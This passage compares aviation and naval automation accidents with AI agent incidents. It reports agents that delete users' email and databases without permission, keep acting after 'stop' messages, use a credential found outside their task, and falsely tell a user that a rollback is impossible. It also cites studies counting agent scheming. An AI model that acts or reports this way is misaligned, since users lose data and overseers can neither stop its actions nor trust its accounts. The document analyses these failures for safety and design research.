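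A stall protection called "alpha floor" then made matters worse. The aircraft had slowed and its wings were meeting the air at a steep angle, so alpha floor automatically applied full thrust. An A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The captain took over at about 500 feet and pushed the column fully forward, but the nose kept rising. He reduced thrust, then gave up on landing and applied full thrust again for a go-around. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and fell onto the airfield, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

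### What the crew could see, hear and know

Two indicators on the pedestal between the pilots showed the stabiliser's position, and two striped wheels beside them turned as it moved. A pilot looking ahead at the runway could not see any of these, and the cockpit was dark. A warning sound called the "whooler" played during continuous trimming with the switch, but not when an autopilot did the trimming. Airbus had originally designed it to sound in both cases. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the sound during the last moments of automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it whenever the autopilot was in command.

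The captain read the working mode display and twice told the first officer that the aircraft was in GO AROUND mode, so Nagoya was not a simple case of mode confusion. The commission suggested three explanations for his repeated instructions to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were engaged, or he may have thought the first officer had already cleared the mode. He may also have believed that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, as his experience on the Boeing 747 might have led him to expect. The A300's "supervisory override" encouraged this belief, because it allowed pilots to help the autopilot with small inputs while it was capturing the landing beam.

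Pilots also could not leave GO AROUND mode just by pressing the LAND button, the obvious choice. They first had to select a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode. The commission thought the crew had probably only pressed LAND, which had no effect. The manual was also misleading on this point. If a pilot changed only the vertical mode, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display while part of the function remained active.

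Both pilots noticed almost at once that the aircraft was too high, and the captain knew why, but neither understood what the autopilots were doing to the stabiliser. As a result, the first officer used the wrong control for half a minute. When he found the right one, the stabiliser was still out of position, and nothing alerted either pilot to the need to trim it back. The captain used the trim switch only in short bursts, which suggested to the commission that he never knew how far out of position the stabiliser was.

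### Why a harder push did not disconnect the autopilot

In most modes, pushing or pulling the A300-600's control column with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot. GO AROUND mode was an exception, for reasons dating from the original design.

At first, force on the column never disconnected the autopilot in any mode. A hard enough push separated the autopilot's motor from the elevators for as long as the push lasted, and the autopilot resumed control when the pilot let go. Airbus provided this as protection against an autopilot that misbehaved, for example by driving the controls hard over. It was an override without disengagement, like the gas pedal in Degani's car, except that Degani's cruise control did not build up an opposing force while he drove. Airbus later changed the response to a 15 kg push in two stages, as the commission's table of the changes records:

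| Version of the autopilot | GO AROUND mode | LAND mode | Other modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Stays engaged | Stays engaged | Stays engaged |
| After the 1988 modification, as at Nagoya | Stays engaged | Disconnects, except in the final phase below 400 feet | Disconnects |
| After the 1993 modification | Disconnects above 400 feet | Disconnects, except in the final phase below 400 feet | Disconnects |

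The same push therefore disconnected the autopilot in one mode, but in another it moved the elevators while the autopilot stayed engaged. In a letter to the FAA, the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), reported that Airbus made the exception below 400 feet because pilots that low would need only slight inputs to refine the approach, and the forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB was not convinced, because the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit. The FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816* identifies an assumption behind the wider design that crews would not keep working against an engaged autopilot.

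An autopilot that disconnects too easily also has drawbacks. Airbus said one benefit of the 1993 modification was that the autopilot would no longer disconnect unintentionally when a pilot gripped the column firmly. But other manufacturers had found ways to manage this problem. According to the NTSB, autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners disconnected at any altitude and in any mode, in response to several inputs such as force on the column or use of the trim switch. The NTSB thought either a disconnection or an alert about the moving stabiliser would probably have prevented the accident.

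Airbus warned pilots in the operating manual that working against the autopilot was "definitely not a normal procedure". It cautioned that the autopilot would keep trimming against the pilot, which would be hazardous only in LAND and GO AROUND modes, and told crews to disconnect the autopilot if the controls behaved abnormally. The commission found the manual confusing because it presented the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but also told pilots not to use it against a normal one, without explaining how to tell the difference. A pilot whose aircraft will not descend has some reason to think the autopilot is malfunctioning. The advice to disconnect the autopilot is also of little use to a pilot who does not know it is on.

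### The precursors

Three earlier crews had got into the same conflict and survived. Their cases come from the commission's appendix on previous incidents.

In March 1985 an A300-600 was descending on autopilot. When it reached the altitude the crew had selected, the autopilot switched to holding that altitude. The crew evidently thought the autopilot was off. They pushed the nose down to continue the descent, and the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser all the way nose-up. When they added thrust, the nose rose to 24 degrees. A change of autopilot mode happened to start moving the stabiliser back, and the captain then took over and used the manual trim, which disengaged the autopilot.

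The incident at Helsinki in January 1989 began almost exactly as Nagoya did. The captain of an A300B4 accidentally triggered the GO levers at 860 feet, with the autopilot already engaged. He pushed against the climb to spare the passengers an unpleasant pull-up. The stabiliser had moved to 8 degrees nose-up by the time the autopilot disengaged, and both pilots still believed the autopilot was on. When the captain decided to go around, the nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. He turned the trim wheel by hand and told the first officer to continue, and the aircraft recovered.

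At Moscow in February 1991, air traffic control told the crew of an A310 to go around. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column forward to reduce the climb, and the autopilot trimmed the nose up against him. The autopilot then switched by itself from GO AROUND to an altitude-capture mode in which, unlike in GO AROUND, pushing the column disconnected it. The pilot was still pushing, so he disconnected it without meaning to, with the stabiliser at 12 degrees nose-up. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft repeatedly stalled, dived and climbed, reaching 11,755 feet on its fourth climb. Throughout, the crew thought the autopilot was still on. They recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally activating the electric trim.

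In this incident a disconnection surprised the crew again, because they did not know it had happened and the autopilot had left the aircraft badly out of trim. A force-disconnect works best before the automation has built up an opposing force, and it needs to be obvious to the pilot.

An incident at Paris Orly weakens any claim that the A300's warning sound alone would have saved Flight 140. In September 1994, five months after Nagoya, the crew of an A310 approaching Orly ran the stabiliser nose-up with the electric trim while pushing the column forward. The warning worked because the autopilot was off, and it sounded for ten seconds. The nose still reached 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered at 830 feet. The interaction fault was different from Nagoya's, since the Orly crew did the trimming themselves.

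### A repair classed as "recommended"

Airbus responded to the 1985 incident with the 1988 modification, which did not cover GO AROUND. After Helsinki and Moscow, it extended the disconnection to GO AROUND above 400 feet, and on 24 June 1993 it sent airlines a service bulletin offering the new software. It classed the bulletin as "recommended", one level below "mandatory", citing "operational benefits and/or passenger comfort". The bulletin did not mention the near-crashes that had prompted the change.

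China Airlines received the bulletin in July and judged that it was not urgent. It decided to have the flight control computers modified when they next needed repair. The airline had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992, so the wait might have been short. But none of them failed between the issue of the bulletin and the accident, so the accident aircraft still had the older software when it flew to Nagoya.

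The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots when the first officer pushed, which would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous condition. It criticised Airbus for taking three to four years to introduce changes after the incidents and for explaining them poorly. It also criticised the French aviation authority for not making the modification compulsory.

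On 3 May 1994, a week after the crash, Taiwan ordered China Airlines to make the modification, and the airline finished by 7 September. France issued an order in August that gave airlines 24 months, and Airbus reclassified the bulletin as mandatory in December. The FAA allowed only 60 days from 2 November for the software and ten days for new warnings in the flight manual. It later rewrote its general autopilot regulation. The modified A300-600 still had the exception below 400 feet, but French investigators reported that another order would deal with it.

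### Crew error or design error

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes "as a chain or a combination" and did not rank them. Several concern the pilots, who engaged the autopilots in the wrong mode, kept pushing, coordinated poorly and transferred control too late. Four concern only the aircraft or its missing modification, including the silent trim and the surge of thrust from alpha floor. Two more concern both, since the commission thought the lever's design contributed to the slip and the unclear manual to the crew's poor understanding. The FAA describes the investigation as focused primarily on crew error, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

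France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, objected to much of the criticism of the design. In comments printed with the commission's report, it argued that every pilot learns to disconnect an automatic system that does not behave as expected, and that both pilots should have recognised from the heavy force on the column that the aircraft was out of trim. The manual's procedure for abnormal pitch behaviour was to grasp the trim wheel, which stops the automatic trimming and corrects its effects even if the pilot does not yet know the cause. The crew at Helsinki had recovered this way. The BEA also said that the first officer had practised this conflict in a simulator in 1992, and that too many alarms are themselves a danger.

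Taiwan's representative replied, in effect, that the crew had little chance of detecting the problem. The extra thrust from the go-around already made the column heavy, so the added force from the stabiliser was hard to distinguish. The captain could not feel the column at all while the first officer was flying. Taiwan also reported that China Airlines did its regular refresher training on another airline's simulator, which moved the stabiliser the wrong way when a pilot overpowered the autopilot. It trimmed with the pilot's push instead of against it, so a pilot who tried this there would have learned that pushing works. The commission knew that the simulator did not reproduce the function but could not determine whether this had contributed to the accident.

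The BEA is right that pressing the disconnect button once at the start would probably have saved the aircraft, and that the crew had been told to press it. But the earlier incidents weigh heavily against attributing the crash mainly to the pilots. Crews at different airlines made the same mistake with the same family of aircraft in 1985, 1989, 1991 and 1994. Six weeks after the crash, the BEA itself recommended that France study a modification to disconnect the autopilot when a pilot overrides it, and make the resulting change mandatory. Even if the crew should have known better, it is reasonable to conclude that changing the software was the more dependable remedy.

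The commission made a similar argument in its recommendations. It wrote that people think less well under high stress, and that routine training cannot fully prepare a crew for a situation they almost never meet. It asked for a review of the automatic flight system that took account of how pilots behave in an emergency.

### Air France 072: holding the throttles by hand

According to the FAA, Air France Flight 072, a Boeing 747, was landing in Tahiti on a clear night in September 1993, seven months before the Nagoya accident. The autopilot was off, but the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, was on. At the point where a crew must either continue to the runway or abandon the landing, the automatic flight system began a go-around. The pilot wanted to land, so he overrode the system by holding the throttles back by hand.

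This worked until the landing, when the lever for the left outboard engine slipped out of his grip and the automation moved it to full forward thrust. With several other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered right, left the runway near the end and came to rest in a lagoon. Everyone got out, four with minor injuries.

This pilot had noticed the conflict, had decided what he wanted and was opposing the right system. But he chose the wrong control, because holding a lever against a motor works only until the pilot lets go. The FAA concludes from both accidents that a pilot who has to override an automatic flight system for any length of time should also disengage it.

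### The Boeing 737 MAX: a procedure that was hard to carry out

In the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air gave a false, very high reading. The software that moved the controls, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had not failed. It used only that sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had specified that MCAS should move the stabiliser nose-down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, and the false reading caused it to do so repeatedly.

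Unlike at Nagoya, the trim switches on the control column worked, and pressing them interrupted MCAS. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Pulling back on the column, which stops other automatic nose-down trimming on a 737, did not stop MCAS. To stop it permanently, the crew had to recognise a runaway stabiliser, turn off the trim motor with two cut-out switches, and from then on trim the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel.

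Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee investigated Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS, the software that repeatedly trimmed the nose down, in the pilots' manual. From take-off, the crew had a vibrating control column warning of a stall and disagreements between their speed and altitude readings. The captain countered the nose-down trim more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to keep up. The override failed because the crew did not work out what they were countering, even though their trim control worked each time they used it.

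A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from another pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Investigators examined this successful override in detail because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the procedure. The pilots correctly moved the cut-out switches within minutes of take-off, but by then MCAS had pushed the stabiliser a long way nose-down, and the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off thrust. At that speed the air presses hard on the stabiliser, and the first officer reported that the manual trim was not working. The flight recorder then shows the electric trim operating again, which implies that one of the pilots had turned it back on. MCAS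 moved the stabiliser nose-down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

In 2019 the NTSB examined Boeing's safety assessment, in which Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted MCAS activity and respond with the existing procedure. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without reproducing the sensor failure and the many alerts that would come with it. As with the A300's autopilot, the safety of the design depended on the crew promptly responding as expected.

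Investigators disagreed about blame here too. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was at fault but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the thrust high, and the resulting speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. These points can both be true, but the second also counts against the procedure, because a manual override that requires low speed is poorly suited to an emergency in which the nose keeps dropping and the speed keeps rising.

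### USS John S. McCain: a loss of steering that never happened

In August 2017, the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain thought their equipment had failed, but it was working and was not overriding their commands. The ship was entering the busy approaches to Singapore before dawn when the captain saw that the sailor at the helm was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He ordered the crew to split the work, leaving steering at the helm and moving engine control to the console beside it.

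The NTSB's 2019 report on the collision found that the crew had accidentally transferred steering to the second console as well. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship straight. After the transfer, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The rudder was working, but it was now controlled from the next console, and nobody there knew this.

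The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The touch-screen controls for the left and right propellers were not linked at that moment, so the sailor at the second console slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept driving the ship forward and tightened the turn. About three minutes after the first report, sailors in the emergency steering compartment at the stern took control of the rudder. The crew also matched the propellers, but the ship had already turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died in the collision.

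The crew noticed the unwanted turn quickly and tried to correct it, but the override failed because they misunderstood what was wrong. Their mode confusion about which station had control led them to follow the procedure for a broken rudder when they only needed to take steering back at the helm. Confusion also affected how they slowed the ship, so an order that should have given them more time made the turn sharper.

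The steering system was in backup manual mode, which let one station take control without the consent of the station that had it. This is useful in an emergency, but it also made the accidental transfer possible. The NTSB named the mode as a contributing factor, along with the bridge team's loss of awareness and its failure to follow the emergency procedure. It identified the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate written procedures for the bridge. The Navy later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on ships of this class with physical ones, whose position a sailor can see and feel.

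## Incident records: AI agents that users could not stop in time

Investigators could reconstruct the last minutes of Flight 140 because the aircraft carried recorders. But when an AI agent acts against its user's wishes, the public evidence is usually a screenshot, a blog post and perhaps a reply from the company that sells it. Several public databases collect these reports. The reports are good evidence of how an attempt to stop an agent can fail, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

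### What the databases hold

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents involving AI agents by what had gone wrong between the agent and the people around it. They searched the 3,754 records held by two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, on 17 June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked each candidate against the news reports behind it and dropped 255, of which 135 did not really involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that had not arisen between an agent and people.

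Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the sample is typical, the search missed more than 200 incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the classification.

The researchers worked out twelve categories of failure from the incidents themselves, revising them over more than sixteen rounds. One incident can belong to several categories. They also coded how independently each agent was working. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each thing the agent did, and high if the agent led the work while the user only delegated, approved or watched. Four categories bear directly on overriding:

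| Category | What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but users had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and did not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
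| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo the action or obtain a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Two of the researchers independently classified a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely on all four categories. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Wang and colleagues use "agent" broadly, and many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots or smart speakers. The 25 low-autonomy intervention failures include complaints about Replika, a companion chatbot that kept making sexual advances after users had rejected them. Replika failed to obey these users, but they were not trying to stop a program that was changing files or accounts. The 17 high-autonomy incidents are closer to the problem of overriding an agent that can use tools.

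These numbers are counts, not rates, because the databases don't record how many times people tried to stop an agent. They include only incidents that became public, so they probably overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in the English-language press. Failures that companies caught internally rarely appear. The 54 high-autonomy incidents in the second row may reflect that autonomy leaves people too little time, but part of this result follows from the definitions, because a user who takes part in every step can object at every step. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

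Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31. An agent that could only report back would have produced a list. The cases illustrate the argument well but do not measure the effect of the set-up, because nobody ran the same model on the same task in different set-ups. Wang and colleagues propose that test. They also note that neither database records how many actions an agent had taken since a person last gave input, or whether anyone could have undone the result. These details are available only for a few well-documented cases.

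### OpenClaw: four messages in three minutes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, but it began deleting email. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post with a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands between her messages. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini computer that hosted the agent, where she ended its processes.

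Within about a minute, Yue had noticed the conflict, understood it and decided to intervene. Her override failed at the later steps for several reasons.

**The agent had probably lost Yue's instruction to wait before it started deleting emails.** She said her inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and that the compacted history no longer contained the instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which had earned her trust. But the test could not have revealed this problem if that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

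According to The Daily Star, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This casts doubt on her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction. However, her question restated the rule, so the model could have produced that reply from the question alone. To find out whether the instruction had been lost, someone would have to examine the text the model was working from when the deletions began.

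**Her stop messages used the same channel as ordinary requests.** They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot is consistent with both. A programmer could fix the first problem by changing the harness's queue-handling code, but the second would require training the model differently.

**Work was already under way.** One command in the screenshot carries a comment about looping until everything old is gone. A command containing a loop can delete batch after batch of messages without further input from the model. If this command worked that way, the loop would have kept running even if the model had processed "stop" and issued no more commands. Wang and colleagues describe an older case at an Australian telecommunications company, whose incident-management bot sent technicians out by mistake and kept doing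 so while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians who had already left.

**The control that worked was on another device.** Yue could give the agent work from her phone but could not end its processes. In 2017, a German man could not use his phone to stop an Amazon Alexa speaker that began playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was out. His neighbours called the police, who went into the flat and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control generally did so from outside the channel they used to give instructions. A stop control on Yue's phone, separate from that channel, would have let her end the processes without running to the other device.

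It is unclear how much Yue lost, and the damage is much less well documented than the failure of the stop messages. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails and is based on a single press report. The commands in the screenshot refer to putting messages in the trash, and most email services let users retrieve messages from there for some time.

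People also disagree about whether OpenClaw was working as designed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI and summarises them automatically. Its entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) classes the event as a malfunction because the agent ignored a critical safety rule. But on Yue's account, nothing had broken when the deletions began. Compaction is designed to shorten the history, and once the rule was gone, the agent did the job as it understood it. Her account explains the deletions better than the next three minutes, when her stop messages did not halt the agent. Anyone who builds an assistant that takes typed instructions presumably intends "stop" to work, so this failure exposes at least a gap in the design. It is also a fault if the harness was supposed to deliver the messages sooner.

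### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from requests in plain language. Several days before the agent deleted anything, he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may alter the software. On the ninth day of the trial, Tom's Hardware reports, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database.

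Lemkin declared the freeze by typing an instruction into the conversation, not by using a lock that rejects every change, as a software team can. Wang and colleagues explain that a typed prohibition is weak because it has the same standing as every other instruction, so the model weighs it against the rest of its task. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the harness treated the agent's commands differently after he declared the freeze. Lemkin's mistake was therefore close to mode confusion, although the system had no freeze mode.

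Lemkin had no chance to send a stop message, because he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. Vanlightly reports that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, which he might have lost permanently if he had believed the agent. According to Replit's "quick start" documentation, which The Stack found, a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint, including any database changes.

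That false statement illustrates a difficulty that cruise control does not have. Operators often ask an agent what it has done, but the answer comes from the same model that caused the trouble and can be wrong even when it sounds confident. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also lists reports that the agent had produced fake data and fabricated test results. The rollback worked because it was ordinary software that kept its own record and did not rely on the model's account.

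Lemkin considered the product defective. He asked on X how anybody could use it for real work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. The company updated its agent after the incident. The Stack was more sceptical of Lemkin, who seemed to have believed the agent's claim that the deletion was final, although the documentation described a way to restore the database.

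Some parts of the product appear to have worked as designed. The harness allowed the agent to run database commands and ran the one it requested, the rollback function did what the documentation promised, and nobody has identified a fault in either. But the agent's claim that no rollback was possible contradicted the product's own documentation, and it is hard to see how anyone could have intended that.

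### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. In April 2026 an agent deleted its production database, meaning the one its customers were relying on, together with the backups stored beside it. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, set out the sequence:

1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data.
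2. It ran into a mismatch in the login credentials and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume was gone.

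Yue had minutes to react, but someone watching every line at PocketOS would have had only nine seconds to read the command, realise that the volume held live data and interrupt the agent. Even a fast interrupt might have failed, because once the request reached Railway, the deletion was running on that company's machines and stopping the agent would not have withdrawn the request. Only a barrier before the request, such as an approval step, or a delay at Railway's end could have given a person time to act.

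Crane had created the token himself to manage web addresses. He wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew it could also delete storage volumes, and that they would never have stored it if they had known. He blamed Railway for issuing tokens that nobody could restrict. Abdelwahab contradicts him in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to one project, but this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. In either version, the operator believed the agent could not do what it did, so had no reason to guard against it.

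The agent also seems to have been wrong about the system. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. News reports gave this "confession" a lot of attention, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be wary of details from the chatbot. The explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question, so it may not accurately describe what led to the deletion.

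The reports differ on the damage because they date from different times. Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". Railway later recovered the database, and according to Abdelwahab the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The old route that the agent had used made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen, which helps to explain why Crane thought they were gone.

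Railway's dashboard had long given users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. A person who had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would have been wrong to expect the same of an agent's deletions through the API. Within days Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

Abdelwahab says Railway's system worked as designed. The request carried a valid token, and the API honoured it as it would have honoured one from a person or a script. Yet Crane reports that Railway's chief executive had at first replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Both statements can be true if the chief executive meant that nobody at Railway wanted such an outcome, but that would mean the builders rejected their own design once they saw the result.

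Crane put much of the blame on Cursor, whose documentation described guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying a production environment. The agent took a destructive step unasked, although both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited this. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and argued that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits. He is right about the instructions, but it is less clear that Cursor's guardrails failed, because his account does not establish whether they were meant to cover a request sent directly to another company.

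He also cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor clearly malfunctioned. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. The user had been relying on Plan Mode, a setting that Cursor marketed as limiting agents to reading until the user approves a plan. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a "critical bug" in how the product enforced Plan Mode. This user needed Cursor to fix a bug, whereas Lemkin, who had much the same experience, needed a control that Replit had not given him.

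### Kiro: an engineer's permissions

Permissions were also at issue at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In mid-December 2025, customers in parts of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to a service that shows their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change the system. Kiro settled on a plan to "delete and recreate the environment".

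Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved had not required it. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent inherited the engineer's place in the approval process along with the engineer's access. The process relied on the holder of those permissions being a person who had made a decision, but here the engineer had left the decision to the agent.

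No published account describes anyone trying to stop Kiro. An interrupt might not have helped much, because stopping the agent after the deletion but before the rebuild would have left customers with no service and nothing restoring it. The time to intervene was before the deletion, when a second engineer could have read the plan and rejected it.

In a published reply to the Financial Times, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption was very small, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

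Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The default is an approval step in the tool, whereas permissions determine what the engineer's account can reach. The broader permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why the approval step didn't prevent it. Either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had turned the approval step off, and Amazon has not publicly said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that the approval step was off but doesn't prove it.

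Amazon says that the agent and the access controls both worked as designed, and that a person had configured them badly. Designers of cockpit automation gave Woods and Sarter much the same answer. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which is compatible with every fact Amazon asserts. Amazon and the employee disagree about who should have prevented the outages. Amazon trained staff afterwards, as one would after a user error. But it also changed the process so that one person's mistake would no longer be enough to cause an outage, which counts against its explanation.

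Amazon's denials also need careful reading. When the Financial Times reported an earlier outage involving a different Amazon coding tool, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which division was affected, not whether the event happened. Fortune (2026) described a later dispute over a series of outages that Amazon staff discussed at a meeting in March. An internal document had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor, but CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

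### Incidents that people post themselves

Each of these four cases became public because somebody had a reason to publicise it, and those reasons shaped the accounts. Crane was in a dispute with two suppliers and had contacted lawyers. Amazon sells Kiro to customers. Yue's account is more credible because it reflects badly on her, but she explained the agent's behaviour from the outside and did not show its logs.

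The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, tries to count such stories as they appear. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, searches X for them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs set out the method in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They collected posts that contained either a screenshot or a link to a shared chat, screened them, scored each report out of nine for how clearly it showed the behaviour they were looking for, and kept those that scored five or more. They identified 698 separate incidents in 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. It has continued to rise since. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the figure for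 June.

These counts do not measure failed stops, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They also included related behaviour, such as a single action against the user's intentions with no attempt to hide it. That could cover OpenClaw's deletions, but also a chatbot's lie in a conversation that nobody was trying to stop.

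The rise is also hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with the number of posts discussing scheming, which grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject does not seem to explain it. But the rise could still come from more people running agents rather than from agents misbehaving more often. The researchers regard links to shared chats as reliable because users cannot doctor them. However, the agents that can do the most damage work through a command line, and the evidence about them is mostly screenshots, which are less reliable because people can edit or crop them.

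Still, the Observatory catches incidents that the older databases miss. Those databases rely heavily on news reports, and an agent that ignores a developer's instruction and ruins an afternoon's work is unlikely to make the news. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by August, mostly from software developers using AI at work, and believes the true number is higher. An incident is counted only if a user notices it, thinks it important and posts it on X. Users have little reason to post when an agent stops as instructed.

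## Surveys and usage logs: how often people are surprised and how they step in

Incident records cannot show how common surprises are, so researchers have surveyed operators about their ordinary work or counted their actions in usage logs. Airline pilots have answered such surveys since the 1980s. The logs of AI agents are much newer and larger than these surveys, but they don't record what users expected.

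### What surprises pilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had flown a highly automated aircraft before were less often surprised (42%, compared with 72% of the others), though only 19 respondents had that experience. Because so few pilots replied, those with surprises to report may be overrepresented. But Sarter and Woods mainly wanted accounts of the surprises, and asked pilots to describe each one in detail.

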